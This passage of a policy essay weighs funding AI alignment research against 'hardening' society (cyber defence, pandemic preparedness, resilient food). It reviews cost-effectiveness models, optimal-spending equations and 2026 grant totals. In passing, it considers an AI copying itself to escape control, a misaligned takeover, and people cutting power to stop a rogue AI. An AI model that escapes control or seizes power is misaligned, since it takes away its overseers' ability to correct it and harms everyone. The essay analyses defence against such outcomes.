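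He also questioned the logarithmic returns, because if the money buys an invention, all of the benefit comes from the last million dollars and none from the first $85 million. The authors answered that early research is cheap and improves the odds of success, and that recent work had made progress in identifying the most promising foods. Their answer seems right for research but is less convincing for the radio network in the 2021 paper, where half the receivers would leave many people out of reach.

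He also objected that the model doesn't discount future benefits, which he thought might reverse the conclusions. Discounting may matter less than he feared, because it shrinks the value of preventing either catastrophe. In a comparison that counts only people alive today, the foods paper puts AI safety at $16 to $12,000 per expected life saved, and preparing for a sudden 10 per cent fall in world food production at $0.20 to $400. However, the food figure comes from earlier work by two of the same authors and relies on similar assumptions about cost.

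Hanea asked how the authors knew the model's structure was sound, since they had tested only the inputs, and whether the food and AI halves were independent. The authors agreed that the two halves are not independent. A nuclear war could destroy chip factories and delay advanced AI, and AI in nuclear command systems could change the chance of war. The authors said they had never meant to move money out of AI safety and had chosen it for comparison because many people consider AI the greatest risk.

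### An AI attacker is missing

The preparations studied in these papers would do very little to prevent a misaligned takeover. Shortwave receivers wouldn't stop an AI from copying itself, and seaweed farms wouldn't help once people had permanently lost control. The models also don't estimate the value of software patches, pathogen detection, laboratory security or clean air, which make up most of the hardening now proposed against AI.

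Resilience and AI safety overlap somewhat. The 2021 paper's list of causes includes cyber attacks on power grids and a pandemic severe enough to keep staff away from work, and either could result from misuse of AI. It also mentions that people might shut down the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI. A government with a tested plan for feeding everyone without power might be readier to do that. The paper doesn't estimate this benefit, which would depend on how likely such a shutdown is and whether it would work.

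The papers also treat recoverable disasters as much less bad than the scenario model did. In that model's example, hardening beat alignment research only if a misuse catastrophe was at least 72 per cent as bad as a takeover. Denkenberger and colleagues use estimates that a global loss of industry would reduce long-term value by 7 or 16 per cent, and a nuclear war by 7 or 42 per cent. Preparation still does well in their models because it is cheap and almost nobody has funded it. Cyber defence doesn't have the same advantage, since it has attracted billion-dollar commitments.

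The foods paper has one finding that does apply to hardening in general, an estimate of how much risk compensation a backup food plan would cause. Research on nuclear winter made nuclear war seem about ten times as deadly, and arsenals then shrank by about 20 per cent during the Cold War. The paper estimates that this reduction cut the potential damage by perhaps 10 per cent. It concludes that awareness of a backup food supply would cancel only about 1 per cent of the supply's benefit, and the survey version raises that to 4 per cent to allow for error. Nuclear planners may not be a good guide to AI companies, but the method would work for AI if someone could measure how companies react to news about defences.

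### Takeoff speed and the old inputs

Neither paper has a variable for takeoff speed. For AI safety, assumptions about speed are part of a single guess about the share of bad outcomes that doubling the research would avert, which ranges from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Someone expecting a very fast takeoff might choose a figure near the bottom of that range, and someone expecting a slower one might choose a higher figure. The model combines these views, so a funder can't tell which takeoff speed the result mostly depends on.

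Timing also affects the value of resilience work. The foods paper acknowledges that advanced AI would cut short the usefulness of its preparations, by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology. Under Sandberg's inputs, though, they stay useful for about 75 years. If superintelligence made them obsolete in five years, they would have a fifteenth of that time to prove useful.

The table lists inputs that a funder would need to revisit before using the models today.

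| Input | Value in the papers | Reason to change it | Change favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 4 to 8% | Many researchers now give higher figures | AI safety |
| Years the preparations stay useful | 20 to 75 | Advanced AI may arrive within a few years | AI safety |
| Cost of preparing | $30 million to $100 million | The authors have raised their estimate for foods | AI safety |
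| Earlier spending on preparation | Under $1 million | Any spending since then lowers the value of the next dollar | AI safety |
| Cost of AI safety research | $6 million per career | AI agents can run routine experiments for a few dollars an hour | AI safety |
| Size of the AI safety field | 500 people, $3 billion | A larger field leaves less for each newcomer to add | Preparation |
| Chance of losing industry | 0.09 to 0.3% a year | AI may help people attack grids or cause pandemics | Preparation |
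| Share of bad AI outcomes averted by doubling research | 3% | Depends on takeoff speed | Either |

The foods paper's estimate of AI risk looks low even by the standards of the time. Its first method gives less than half the roughly 10 per cent that Toby Ord's *The Precipice* assigns to unaligned AI, although the paper notes that its total of 16 per cent for all existential risks agrees with Ord's. The funding figures are also out of date. The paper's 2022 estimate of spending on AI safety was about $10 million a year, and Resolution alone now has a grant of up to $160 million.

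A rough calculation shows how much such changes matter. If both sides of the comparison are lognormal, the confidence that preparation wins is

Φ(ln *R* / *s*).

Here *R* is the median value of a dollar spent on preparation divided by that of a dollar spent on AI safety, and *s* measures the combined spread of the two distributions. Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. For the average dollar in Model 2, the published ranges imply an *R* of about 4.5 and an *s* of about 2.4, so the formula gives 74 per cent, close to the 76 per cent from the full simulation. The next table starts from the published confidence for the last dollar and changes one thing at a time.

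| Version | As published | AI safety does ten times as much per dollar | AI safety does a tenth as much per dollar | Preparations last only five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, Model 1 | 88% | 69% | 97% | 76% |
| Industry, Model 2 | 50% | 16% | 84% | 28% |
| Foods, survey | 84% | 57% | 96% | 69% |
| Foods, Sandberg | 93% | 66% | 99% | 59% |

Three of the four versions still favour preparation after any one of these changes. If AI safety work achieves ten times as much and the preparations last only five years, confidence in preparation falls to between 6 and 50 per cent, and none of the four versions favours it. A funder who expects powerful AI soon and thinks it very dangerous should not rely on the published results. One who thinks the AI safety field has become crowded could find them too cautious in favouring preparation.

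AI could also make the preparations more necessary during those five years. In Model 2, cutting their useful life from 20 years to 5 would leave a quarter of their value. To offset that loss, the yearly chance of losing industry would have to rise from 0.09 to 0.36 per cent. A model of hardening against AI should estimate whether AI-assisted attackers could raise it that far, a question that was outside the scope of these papers.

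### What a direct comparison would need

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) models total spending on AI risk but not how to divide it. A model that addressed the division would have to compare specific AI-oriented hardening projects, such as patching utilities' software or screening DNA orders, with specific alignment projects on the same scale.

The five-step chain would still work for misuse, with the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack as the first step and the share of its harm that a project prevents as the fourth. The estimate for takeover could use the scenario model's probabilities of an attempt and of its success at each takeoff speed. Each run of the simulation should first pick a takeoff speed, then use it for both hardening and alignment research. Otherwise some runs would compare hardening in a slow takeoff with alignment research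 in a fast one.

The Unjournal's reviews suggest further improvements. The modellers could include an option to spend nothing, vary the inputs on both sides, and recruit estimators who don't work for either cause. They could also report the average risk removed alongside the confidence, so that a long shot doesn't look worse than it is.

The share of harm prevented would probably still be the hardest input to estimate. The poll's estimate and Sandberg's differed by a factor of 13 for a fairly simple plan involving radios and printed instructions. The gap could easily be wider for defences against an AI that adapts to them. The with-and-without tests of individual defences described earlier would narrow the gap more than another survey would.

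## How much would it be worth spending on the two together?

Better estimates of what each field achieves would help a funder divide a budget, but the budget itself may be far too small. In the scenario model's example, spending the first billion dollars on the better field instead of the other reduced risk by only an extra 0.036 percentage points. Spending a second billion on the other field would reduce risk by about another 0.23 points, over six times as much.

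That comparison overstates the case for the bigger budget, because choosing well costs nothing extra and the second billion has to be raised. Whether it is worth raising depends on how much people should be willing to pay to reduce the risk, which the Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to estimate in 2025.

### From one life to a share of GDP

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. This figure, called the value of a statistical life, reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

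Jones applies the figure to AI:

1. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000 per person.
2. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so this is more than a year's output.
3. If the danger falls within the next two decades, people could spread the payment over 20 years. That comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 per cent of GDP, which he rounds to 5.

The calculation counts only people alive today and assumes that the money removes the whole risk. If the money could remove only half of it, people should pay at most half as much.

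Covid-19 suggests that societies do pay sums like this. The United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Jones thinks the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

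He doesn't claim that 4 per cent was the right amount to spend on Covid. People who stayed at home were also protecting themselves, whereas someone who pays for alignment research gets almost none of the benefit. The pandemic is therefore better evidence of how much people value safety than of how much they would voluntarily pay for it.

### The equation for optimal spending

In Jones's model, a society divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk. It should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would have done if people had consumed it. That gives

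*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

- *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, so the left side is spending divided by consumption.
- *η* is effectiveness, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent.
- *δ* is the risk that remains at that level of spending.
- *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of it.

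With values he considers cautious (0.01 for *η* and 1 per cent for *δ*), the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

Both *η* and *δ* change as spending rises, so the full model also needs a formula for the risk:

*δ* = *δ*₀ × [1 − *φ* + *φ* × (1 − *ξ*)^(*Ts*)]

*δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and *φ* is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove. *T* is the number of years until the danger arrives, so *Ts* is total spending measured in years of GDP. The effectiveness parameter *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. The baseline sets *δ*₀ at 1 per cent, *φ* and *ξ* at a half, and *T* at ten years. Spending one year's GDP would then cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent.

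Even with such weak returns, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade. If money could remove only a fifth of the risk, the figure would be 5.9 per cent. More effective spending doesn't always justify a larger budget. Raising *ξ* from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the optimal share from 7.2 to 15.8 per cent, but at 0.8 it falls to 12.5 per cent, because less money is then needed to remove most of the risk that spending can remove.

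Jones also ran 10 million Monte Carlo simulations. In the main version, the risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, the removable share of that risk from 0 to 100 per cent, *ξ* from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time available from 5 to 20 years.

| Version | Average best share of GDP | Best share is zero | Best share is at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version, counting only people alive today | 8.1% | 33.1% of runs | 65.1% of runs |
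| Also counting one future generation of the same size | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The best amount to spend is zero when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. But in most runs, at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no value. Jones adds in slides from August 2025 that a third of 1 per cent, about $100 billion a year, is straightforward to justify.

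Each run behind the 8.1 per cent average calculates the best spending for a society that knows its own risk and how effective its spending would be. A real government has to choose one amount without knowing either, so the average isn't quite a recommendation.

### A problem with the units

The published shares also fail a simple check. Spending 15.8 per cent of income for ten years costs each person 1.58 years of income, or about $88,000 at $56,000 a year. That lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, so by the reasoning the model starts from, nobody should accept the deal.

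In the equations, the reduction in risk seems to be based on ten years of spending, but the cost weighed against the value of life covers only one year. If the cost also covers all ten years and nothing else changes, the best baseline share is zero. By a rough calculation, zero would also be best in about five-sixths of the main simulations, instead of a third.

Large budgets can still be justified if the risk is higher or if we give some weight to future people. With the cost corrected, some spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, the lower of the survey's two medians, the best amount to spend is about 8 per cent of GDP a year. If the risk is only 1 per cent but we also count one future generation, it is about 5 per cent.

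### One number for every kind of spending

The model gives no basis for dividing this money between the two fields, because its formula treats a million dollars' worth of masks and a million dollars' worth of alignment research as the same spending, with the same effect on the risk. Ranking them would require a separate *φ* and *ξ* for each field.

Almost no data exist for even the single *ξ*. Jones treats every value between 0 and 0.99 as equally likely, which is a fair way to express ignorance. In his baseline, it would cost a year of American GDP, about $30 trillion, to remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk. In the scenario model's example, $1 billion removed about that much, partly because the starting risk was far larger. Both figures are guesses, and they differ by a factor of 30,000. Jones ends his slides by asking which strategies would be effective, and lists slowing down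 to invest in safety research and concentrating on narrow AI as possibilities.

Under Jones's formula, the first billion dollars is hardly more useful than the hundredth billion, whereas the Denkenberger papers assume that returns fall steeply. A government could therefore accept the formula for a programme the size of the defence budget and still expect the best few projects to do far better than it predicts.

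### If nothing works in a fast takeoff

Suppose neither hardening nor alignment research achieves anything in a fast takeoff, while half of the risk in slower takeoffs can be removed. Then *φ* for the whole risk falls as the share of risk from fast takeoffs rises. The table uses the baseline values, the corrected cost and two levels of total risk.

| Share of the risk that lies in fast takeoffs | Best share of GDP if total risk is 5% | Best share of GDP if total risk is 10% |
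|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| A quarter | 5.1% | 12.7% |
| Half | 0.6% | 8.3% |
| Two-thirds | 0 | 3.8% |
| Three-quarters | 0 | 0.6% |

In the scenario model's example, about two-thirds of the takeover risk came from fast takeoffs. Someone with that view would spend nothing if the total risk were 5 per cent, and nearly 4 per cent of GDP if it were 10 per cent. Spending drops to zero so suddenly because the formula gives the first dollars no special advantage. The zeros are therefore a poor argument against a small programme of unusually good projects.

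This assumption weakens the case for both fields together, so it gives a funder no reason to move money from hardening to alignment research unless alignment research would still work in a fast takeoff and hardening would not. In that case, *φ* would fall for hardening but not for alignment research, which a model with a single *φ* can't represent.

### What would have to be true

When nobody knows how effective a project is, a funder can ask how effective it would have to be. In October 2025, RAND published a report that takes this approach to preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks. The report, *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger, explores what must be true for the benefits of each approach to justify its cost. The simplest form of this break-even reasoning is

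required fall in probability = cost of the project / cost of the disaster.

The example for hardening is the foundation's $100 million wastewater project. A rough stand-in for alignment is the New Lines Institute's (2026) proposal to spend $1.5 billion over five years on federally coordinated research into neuro-symbolic AI for safety-critical uses. Neuro-symbolic AI combines learned networks with explicit rules. The research is meant to make systems reliable, not to address hidden goals, but like alignment research it would change the AI system itself. The table values each life at $10 million and counts only the roughly 340 million people in the United States.

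| Project | Disaster | Cost of the disaster | Required fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wastewater testing, $100 million | Engineered outbreak that kills 1 million Americans | $10 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Reliability research, $1.5 billion | AI accident | $10 billion | 15 in 100 |
| Reliability research, $1.5 billion | Takeover that kills everyone | $3,400 trillion | 1 in 2.3 million |

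The wastewater project could break even by saving some of an outbreak's victims, even though it would rarely prevent the outbreak entirely. If the chance of such an outbreak during the detectors' working life is 1 per cent, they have to prevent one death in a thousand to break even. If the chance is only one in 10,000, they have to prevent one in ten, which would be hard for a warning system to achieve. A takeoff that made the detectors obsolete early would also raise the requirement, because it would reduce the chance of an outbreak while they were still useful.

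How effective the reliability research must be to break even depends almost entirely on which disaster it is meant to prevent. Jackson writes that the accident scenarios in the 2025 report cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. If the research is meant to prevent a single $10 billion accident, it would have to be strikingly successful, though it could also break even by preventing many smaller accidents. If it is meant to prevent a takeover, a tiny effect would be enough, but it is hard to explain why more reliable software in a hospital, for example, would stop an AI trying to seize control. A funder should insist on that explanation before using the larger figure.

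The same method explains why optimal spending is zero in the corrected Jones model. A $100 million project to prevent takeover breaks even if it lowers the risk by about three in 100 million. At the baseline, the model implies that the first $100 million lowers it by about one in 100 million. Anyone who has good reason to think a particular project would lower the risk by more than three in 100 million should fund it, regardless of the model's optimum for the economy as a whole.

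Break-even analysis compares a project with doing nothing, which is the comparison the reviewer Alex Bates missed in the resilient foods paper. It doesn't rank projects, so even if both fields passed easily, the funder would still have to estimate which passed by more.

### Why a field may be unable to use the money

One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year. At $300,000 per researcher, that would pay for a million alignment researchers, far more than exist. The amount of money a field can use well in a given period, called its absorptive capacity, can be much smaller than the amount worth spending in the long run.

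The time it takes to train researchers is one limit on useful spending. A field of 1,000 competent researchers that doubled every year would take ten years to reach a million, and by then the danger in the baseline model would have arrived. Even that growth rate is optimistic, because each newcomer needs supervision from someone who would otherwise be doing research. If funding grows faster than the supply of researchers, employers bid up salaries for the same staff or fund weaker projects. Resolution's slow build-up of staff is one example of this limit.

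A shortage of applicants doesn't seem to be the main problem. More than 3,700 people applied to a single policy fellowship, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. That figure doesn't show how many could do the work, and policy needs different skills from alignment research, but it suggests that people would take up funded training and supervision.

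ARI, an advocacy group, wants the federal government to fund research on AI assurance (ways to check that AI systems are safe) because philanthropic funding is too limited. It cites as a precedent the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose grants it credits with increasing biotechnology innovation without crowding out private investment. The NIH also shows the risk of growing a budget quickly. Congress doubled the NIH's funding between 1998 and 2003, then let growth stall. Universities had hired staff and built laboratories expecting more money, and the share of grant applications that succeeded fell sharply. A government that wants a much larger alignment field would probably do better to promise steady growth over several years than to spend the whole sum at once.

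Some hardening work can use new money faster than alignment research can, because a government can order masks or air filters from industries that already make them. Other hardening work is short of people, as alignment research is. In the British software exercise, too few people were available to check the flaws that AI found. AI agents let alignment researchers spend money without hiring, but only on work that people can set up and check.

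If the budget is large enough, these limits could affect how the money is divided more than any estimate of marginal value does. If alignment research could make good use of only $5 billion next year, a government with $100 billion would have to spend the rest on hardening or save it, even if it thought alignment research did more good per dollar. A foundation with $100 million is much less likely to have more than a whole field can use, but it could easily have more than a single new research group can use in a year.

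## How neglected is hardening, given existing security spending?

Preparation did well in the Denkenberger papers largely because almost nobody had funded it. Whether hardening against AI is similarly neglected depends on what counts as hardening. Companies and governments will spend about $250 billion on information security in 2026, and hardening is very crowded if all of that counts. But perhaps only a billion dollars goes to cyber defence aimed at attackers with advanced AI.

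If returns are logarithmic, as those papers assume, the next dollar is worth *k* / *M*, where *M* is current spending and *k* measures how much good it does to raise spending by a given proportion. For the same *k*, using $1 billion for *M* instead of $250 billion therefore makes the estimated value of the next dollar 250 times as high.

### Who spends what

The largest figure is for world spending on information security, which the research company Gartner (2025) put at $213 billion in 2025. Gartner expected attackers' use of AI to help drive further growth, and its latest forecast for 2026 is $247.5 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog. The one-year rise of about $34 billion is far more than all the grants described below combined.

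Gartner (2026) also tracks a smaller market, "securing AI", which is mainly what businesses spend to protect their own AI systems. It expects this spending to reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027, up 68.7 per cent, which implies about $2.8 billion in 2026. Because the money mainly protects AI systems, the total is a poor guide to whether a hospital could withstand an attacker who uses AI.

No comparable total exists for biodefence. In the 2024 fiscal year, the US Congress gave about $2.8 billion to three of the main federal programmes, which pay for developing vaccines and treatments, buying them, and maintaining the national stockpile of medical supplies. Total spending is higher, because this figure leaves out military work, most basic research and spending by every other country.

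Grants aimed at AI are much smaller. In June 2026, Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience. The programme covers biology, cyber defence, model safety and AI's effects on young people, and only the first two are hardening. He gave no breakdown, but if the four areas got equal shares, hardening would get more than $65 million.

Later announcements do not make the split clear. On 1 October, the OpenAI Foundation's website still showed the June essay as its latest news on resilience. In December, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and had paid out several hundred million. That matches the plan the foundation's chair, Taylor, announced in the spring in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, to spread at least $1 billion across disease research,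 jobs, AI resilience and community programmes.

The Hewlett Foundation (2026) has promised $100 million over five years. Some of it will help defend power grids, water systems and hospitals against attackers who use AI, and some will support international rules, which don't count as hardening. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026, according to its message in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*. Its priorities include protective equipment, clean air, policy work and training more people for the field.

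OpenAI's own $1 billion commitment to cyber defence is larger than all of these, but it comes as subsidised tools, training and support. These could cost OpenAI well under $1 billion to provide, and they could be worth much less than that figure suggests to a water utility that has nobody to run the tools.

The dominant grant in alignment research is Coefficient Giving's $160 million to Resolution, of which $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026). Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

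The Alignment Project, which UK AISI leads, has raised £27 million from governments, companies and charities, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and several philanthropies set up in late 2023, has just over $10 million for safety research and testing, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

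The largest gap in the figures is what AI companies spend on their own alignment work. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company invests "heavily" but gives no amount. Even a published promise can be hard to check. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on superintelligence. It dissolved the team the following year, and people familiar with the team's work told reporters that the team had never received that much.

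| Spending | Amount | Period | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World information security | $247.5 billion | 2026 forecast | Software Strategies Blog, from Gartner | Security products and services of all kinds |
| Securing AI systems | About $2.8 billion | 2026, implied by the 2027 forecast | Gartner | Mainly businesses protecting their own AI |
| US biodefence | About $2.8 billion | Fiscal year 2024 | Congress's appropriations | Three federal programmes |
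| OpenAI's cyber defence commitment | $1 billion | Announced September 2026 | The Straits Times | Subsidised tools, training and support |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Over $130 million | First grants, June 2026 | Zaremba | Hardening, model safety and young people |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | Over $100 million | 2026 | Astral Codex Ten | Equipment, clean air, policy and training |
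| Hewlett Foundation | $100 million | Five years from 2026 | Hewlett Foundation | Infrastructure, new technologies and governance |
| Resolution | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | Announced July 2026 | Resolution | Alignment theory and experiments |
| Redwood Research | $36 million | Reported September 2026 | Stan | AI safety research |
| Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million) | Since July 2025 | UK AISI | Alignment grants |
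| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Since late 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Safety research and model testing |
| AI companies' own alignment work | Unknown | | | |

The three hardening programmes come to about $250 million, counting one year of Hewlett's money and all of the OpenAI Foundation's. The four alignment grants and funds come to about $242 million. The totals are this close partly by luck, since the periods differ and both lists are incomplete. Still, they are not evidence that philanthropists have clearly neglected one field in favour of the other.

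These totals can also change quickly. Without Resolution's grant, the alignment total would be about $82 million. By the formula, that grant cut the value of the next alignment dollar by two-thirds, although Resolution had barely started to spend it. Promised money should probably count in full only when it would pay for the same work as a new grant, at about the same time.

### A smaller denominator needs a smaller numerator

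The $247.5 billion for security includes companies' own spending, but the $242 million for alignment does not, so the two figures don't show that hardening is a thousand times as crowded as alignment. AI companies' alignment work should count too, at least where it addresses the same failures as a grant would.

The value of the next dollar also depends on *k*, which changes with the definition of the field. Suppose, with invented figures, that doubling all information security spending would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyber attack by 1 percentage point, and doubling the $1 billion of AI-specific defences would cut it by 0.05 points. The narrow field is about 250 times smaller, but doubling it achieves only a twentieth as much, so a dollar there does about 12 times as much good, not the 250 times a funder would estimate from *M* alone.

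A better denominator counts each existing dollar by how far it does the job that the new grant would do. If *a* is that share for general security spending, then

*M* = AI-specific spending + *a* × general spending.

The next table uses $1 billion for the first term and $247.5 billion for general spending, and holds *k* fixed.

| Share of general spending that does the same job (*a*) | *M* | Value of the next dollar, compared with counting everything |
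|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | About 250 times |
| 0.1% | $1.2 billion | About 200 times |
| 1% | $3.5 billion | About 70 times |
| 10% | $26 billion | About 10 times |
| 100% | $248.5 billion | 1 |

Whether the overlap is 1 per cent or 10 per cent changes the value of a dollar sevenfold, though the difference between zero and 0.1 per cent hardly matters. A funder could roughly estimate the overlap from the budgets of the organisations it wants to help. It might be high for a tool that protects large banks, which already buy similar tools, and close to zero for one that protects a rural water utility with no security staff.

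Even the AI-specific $1 billion is small when divided among the places that need help. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If OpenAI's whole commitment were worth its face value and split evenly among them, each would get $20,000, enough to hire a security engineer for a month or two.

Existing spending is smaller relative to philanthropic funding in biology than in cyber defence. The $2.8 billion for the three American programmes is less than 30 times Coefficient Giving's biosecurity budget, compared with a factor of about 250 for cyber defence. Even large total spending can fall far short of what is needed. In 2022, the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that the world needed about $31 billion a year for pandemic preparedness, including roughly $10 billion in extra international funding.

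There is some direct evidence of unmet demand for alignment funding. In the Alignment Project's first round, UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. The 41 full proposals it rejected are a better guide to what another funder could buy than the roughly 700 applications it rejected earlier, though reviewers may have had good reasons to reject the 41 too.

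### What existing security budgets miss

Companies buy security to protect themselves and usually ignore losses that fall on others. Suppose a water utility has a 20 per cent chance of a serious attack over the next decade, and a $1 million defence would halve it. If an attack would cost the utility $4 million, the defence saves the utility $400,000 on average, so the utility will not buy it. If the attack would also cost nearby hospitals and households $40 million, the defence saves $4.4 million in total on average, more than four times its price.

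In 1998, the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police find a stolen car. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, so thefts fell across whole cities, and the owners who paid for it received only about a tenth of the benefit. A visible steering lock may instead send the thief to the next car. Some of the $247.5 billion probably has the same effect, moving attackers from well-defended companies to poorly defended ones.

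Security spending is also concentrated in organisations that can afford it. Zaremba expects large companies to pay for their own cyber defence and wants the OpenAI Foundation to concentrate on important organisations with fewer resources. Hewlett and OpenAI have chosen similar targets, so a new funder should check which utilities and hospitals those two plan to reach. Otherwise, all three funders could choose the same well-run city utility because it is the easiest to work with.

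Security budgets also tend to favor the kind of attack that happened last. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the US government built up large supplies of anthrax vaccine. A New York Times investigation in 2021 found that the vaccine had taken nearly half of the national stockpile's budget for most of the previous decade. When Covid-19 arrived, the stockpile had far too few masks. Counting all that spending as preparation for an engineered respiratory virus would have greatly overstated how prepared the world was.

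This is a problem for hardening against AI because the worst attacks have not happened yet. A hospital's security chief can easily get money to defend against the kind of ransomware that struck last year, but will struggle to get it for an attack that only next year's models could carry out.

### The case for leaving it to the market and governments

There is a decent argument that hardening is already crowded when it comes to software. An AI that breaks into a network uses flaws that a human could also use, so a patch works against both. Most of what companies already buy, such as backups, better passwords and separate networks for important machines, would still be useful against an attacker with AI. Security companies also expect attackers to use AI, and the industry's revenue is growing by tens of billions of dollars a year. Spending on cyber defence is roughly $28 million an hour, so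 on this view an extra $100 million from a philanthropist would add about three and a half hours' worth of spending.

The argument works best for organisations that can afford security and would bear most of the loss themselves. It is weaker for small utilities and weaker still for clean indoor air, because no comparable industry sells protection against engineered pandemics. General security spending also does little against attackers who work much faster than defenders can install patches.

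Governments sometimes pay for protection once the harm is visible, but they seem readier to fund the response to an emergency than preparation for the next one. In 2020, the US government committed more than $10 billion to Covid vaccines within months. In 2022, after about a million Americans had died, President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress did not approve it. A funder should therefore not assume that a first AI disaster would lead to lasting budgets, and some disasters would be too severe to recover from.

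### Adding to public money, or replacing it

If a government cuts its own spending by *d* dollars for every dollar a foundation gives, each dollar granted adds only 1 − *d* dollars to total spending. Foreign aid for health is one of the few areas where researchers have measured this. In 2010, Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated that each dollar of aid to governments in developing countries led them to cut their own health spending by between $0.43 and $1.14. At those rates, a $100 million grant would add $57 million to total spending at best and lower it by $14 million at worst. Aid to organisations outside government was associated with higher public spending.

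A reanalysis two years later found that the displacement largely disappeared when a few outlying data points were removed. The original finding is therefore shaky, and American town councils may not behave like health ministries in poor countries. It still suggests asking, before paying for something a public body already buys, whether that body will cut its own spending in response. A council that receives free security tools from OpenAI could cut its security budget, then lack the money to replace them if the subsidy ended.

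Displacement is less likely where there is no public budget to cut. Public funding can also attract more money. The Alignment Project began with over £15 million from a coalition that included public agencies, and new partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and an Australian government department, brought the total to £27 million. We can't tell from this whether the governments would have paid more without the companies.

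Influencing how public money is spent may do more than adding to it. If a $10 million policy programme made the three American biodefence programmes 1 per cent more effective, the gain would be worth $28 million a year. An improvement of only 0.36 per cent would cover the policy programme's cost within a year. Such work can fail completely, and its funders will find it hard to show what they changed. Hewlett and Coefficient Giving both fund policy work.

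### The money from AI shares

Donations from AI company shareholders could soon change every figure for grants. In September, Stan reported Berger's projection that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Anthropic went public in November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private, but Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reported a private funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with a listing expected in 2027.

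*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) calculates that Anthropic's charitable commitments were worth about $144 billion on 23 November. About $74 billion of that is in the company's Public Benefit Fund, and the rest is employees' pledged shares and Anthropic's matching gifts. Each $1 change in the share price changes the total by about $1.6 billion. The seven founders have also pledged 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but the company's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

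Little of this money can reach grantees soon. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027. The Public Benefit Fund has not announced a timetable. Many donors will probably use donor-advised funds, which give an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on. Fortune (2026) reports that these funds hold more than $300 billion in the United States and pay out only about a quarter of it each year.

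A foundation's assets can far exceed its grants. The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41 million that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its grants were small partly because it received most of its stake only in October. The $1 billion it approved in 2026 is a large increase, but still less than 1 per cent of those assets.

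The projections may be too high. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* points out that she assumes people give around 10 per cent a year, while wealthy people in earlier booms gave 1 or 1.5 per cent. At those rates, the $37 billion would fall to between $3.7 billion and $5.6 billion. The same contributor thinks the estimate could also be far too low.

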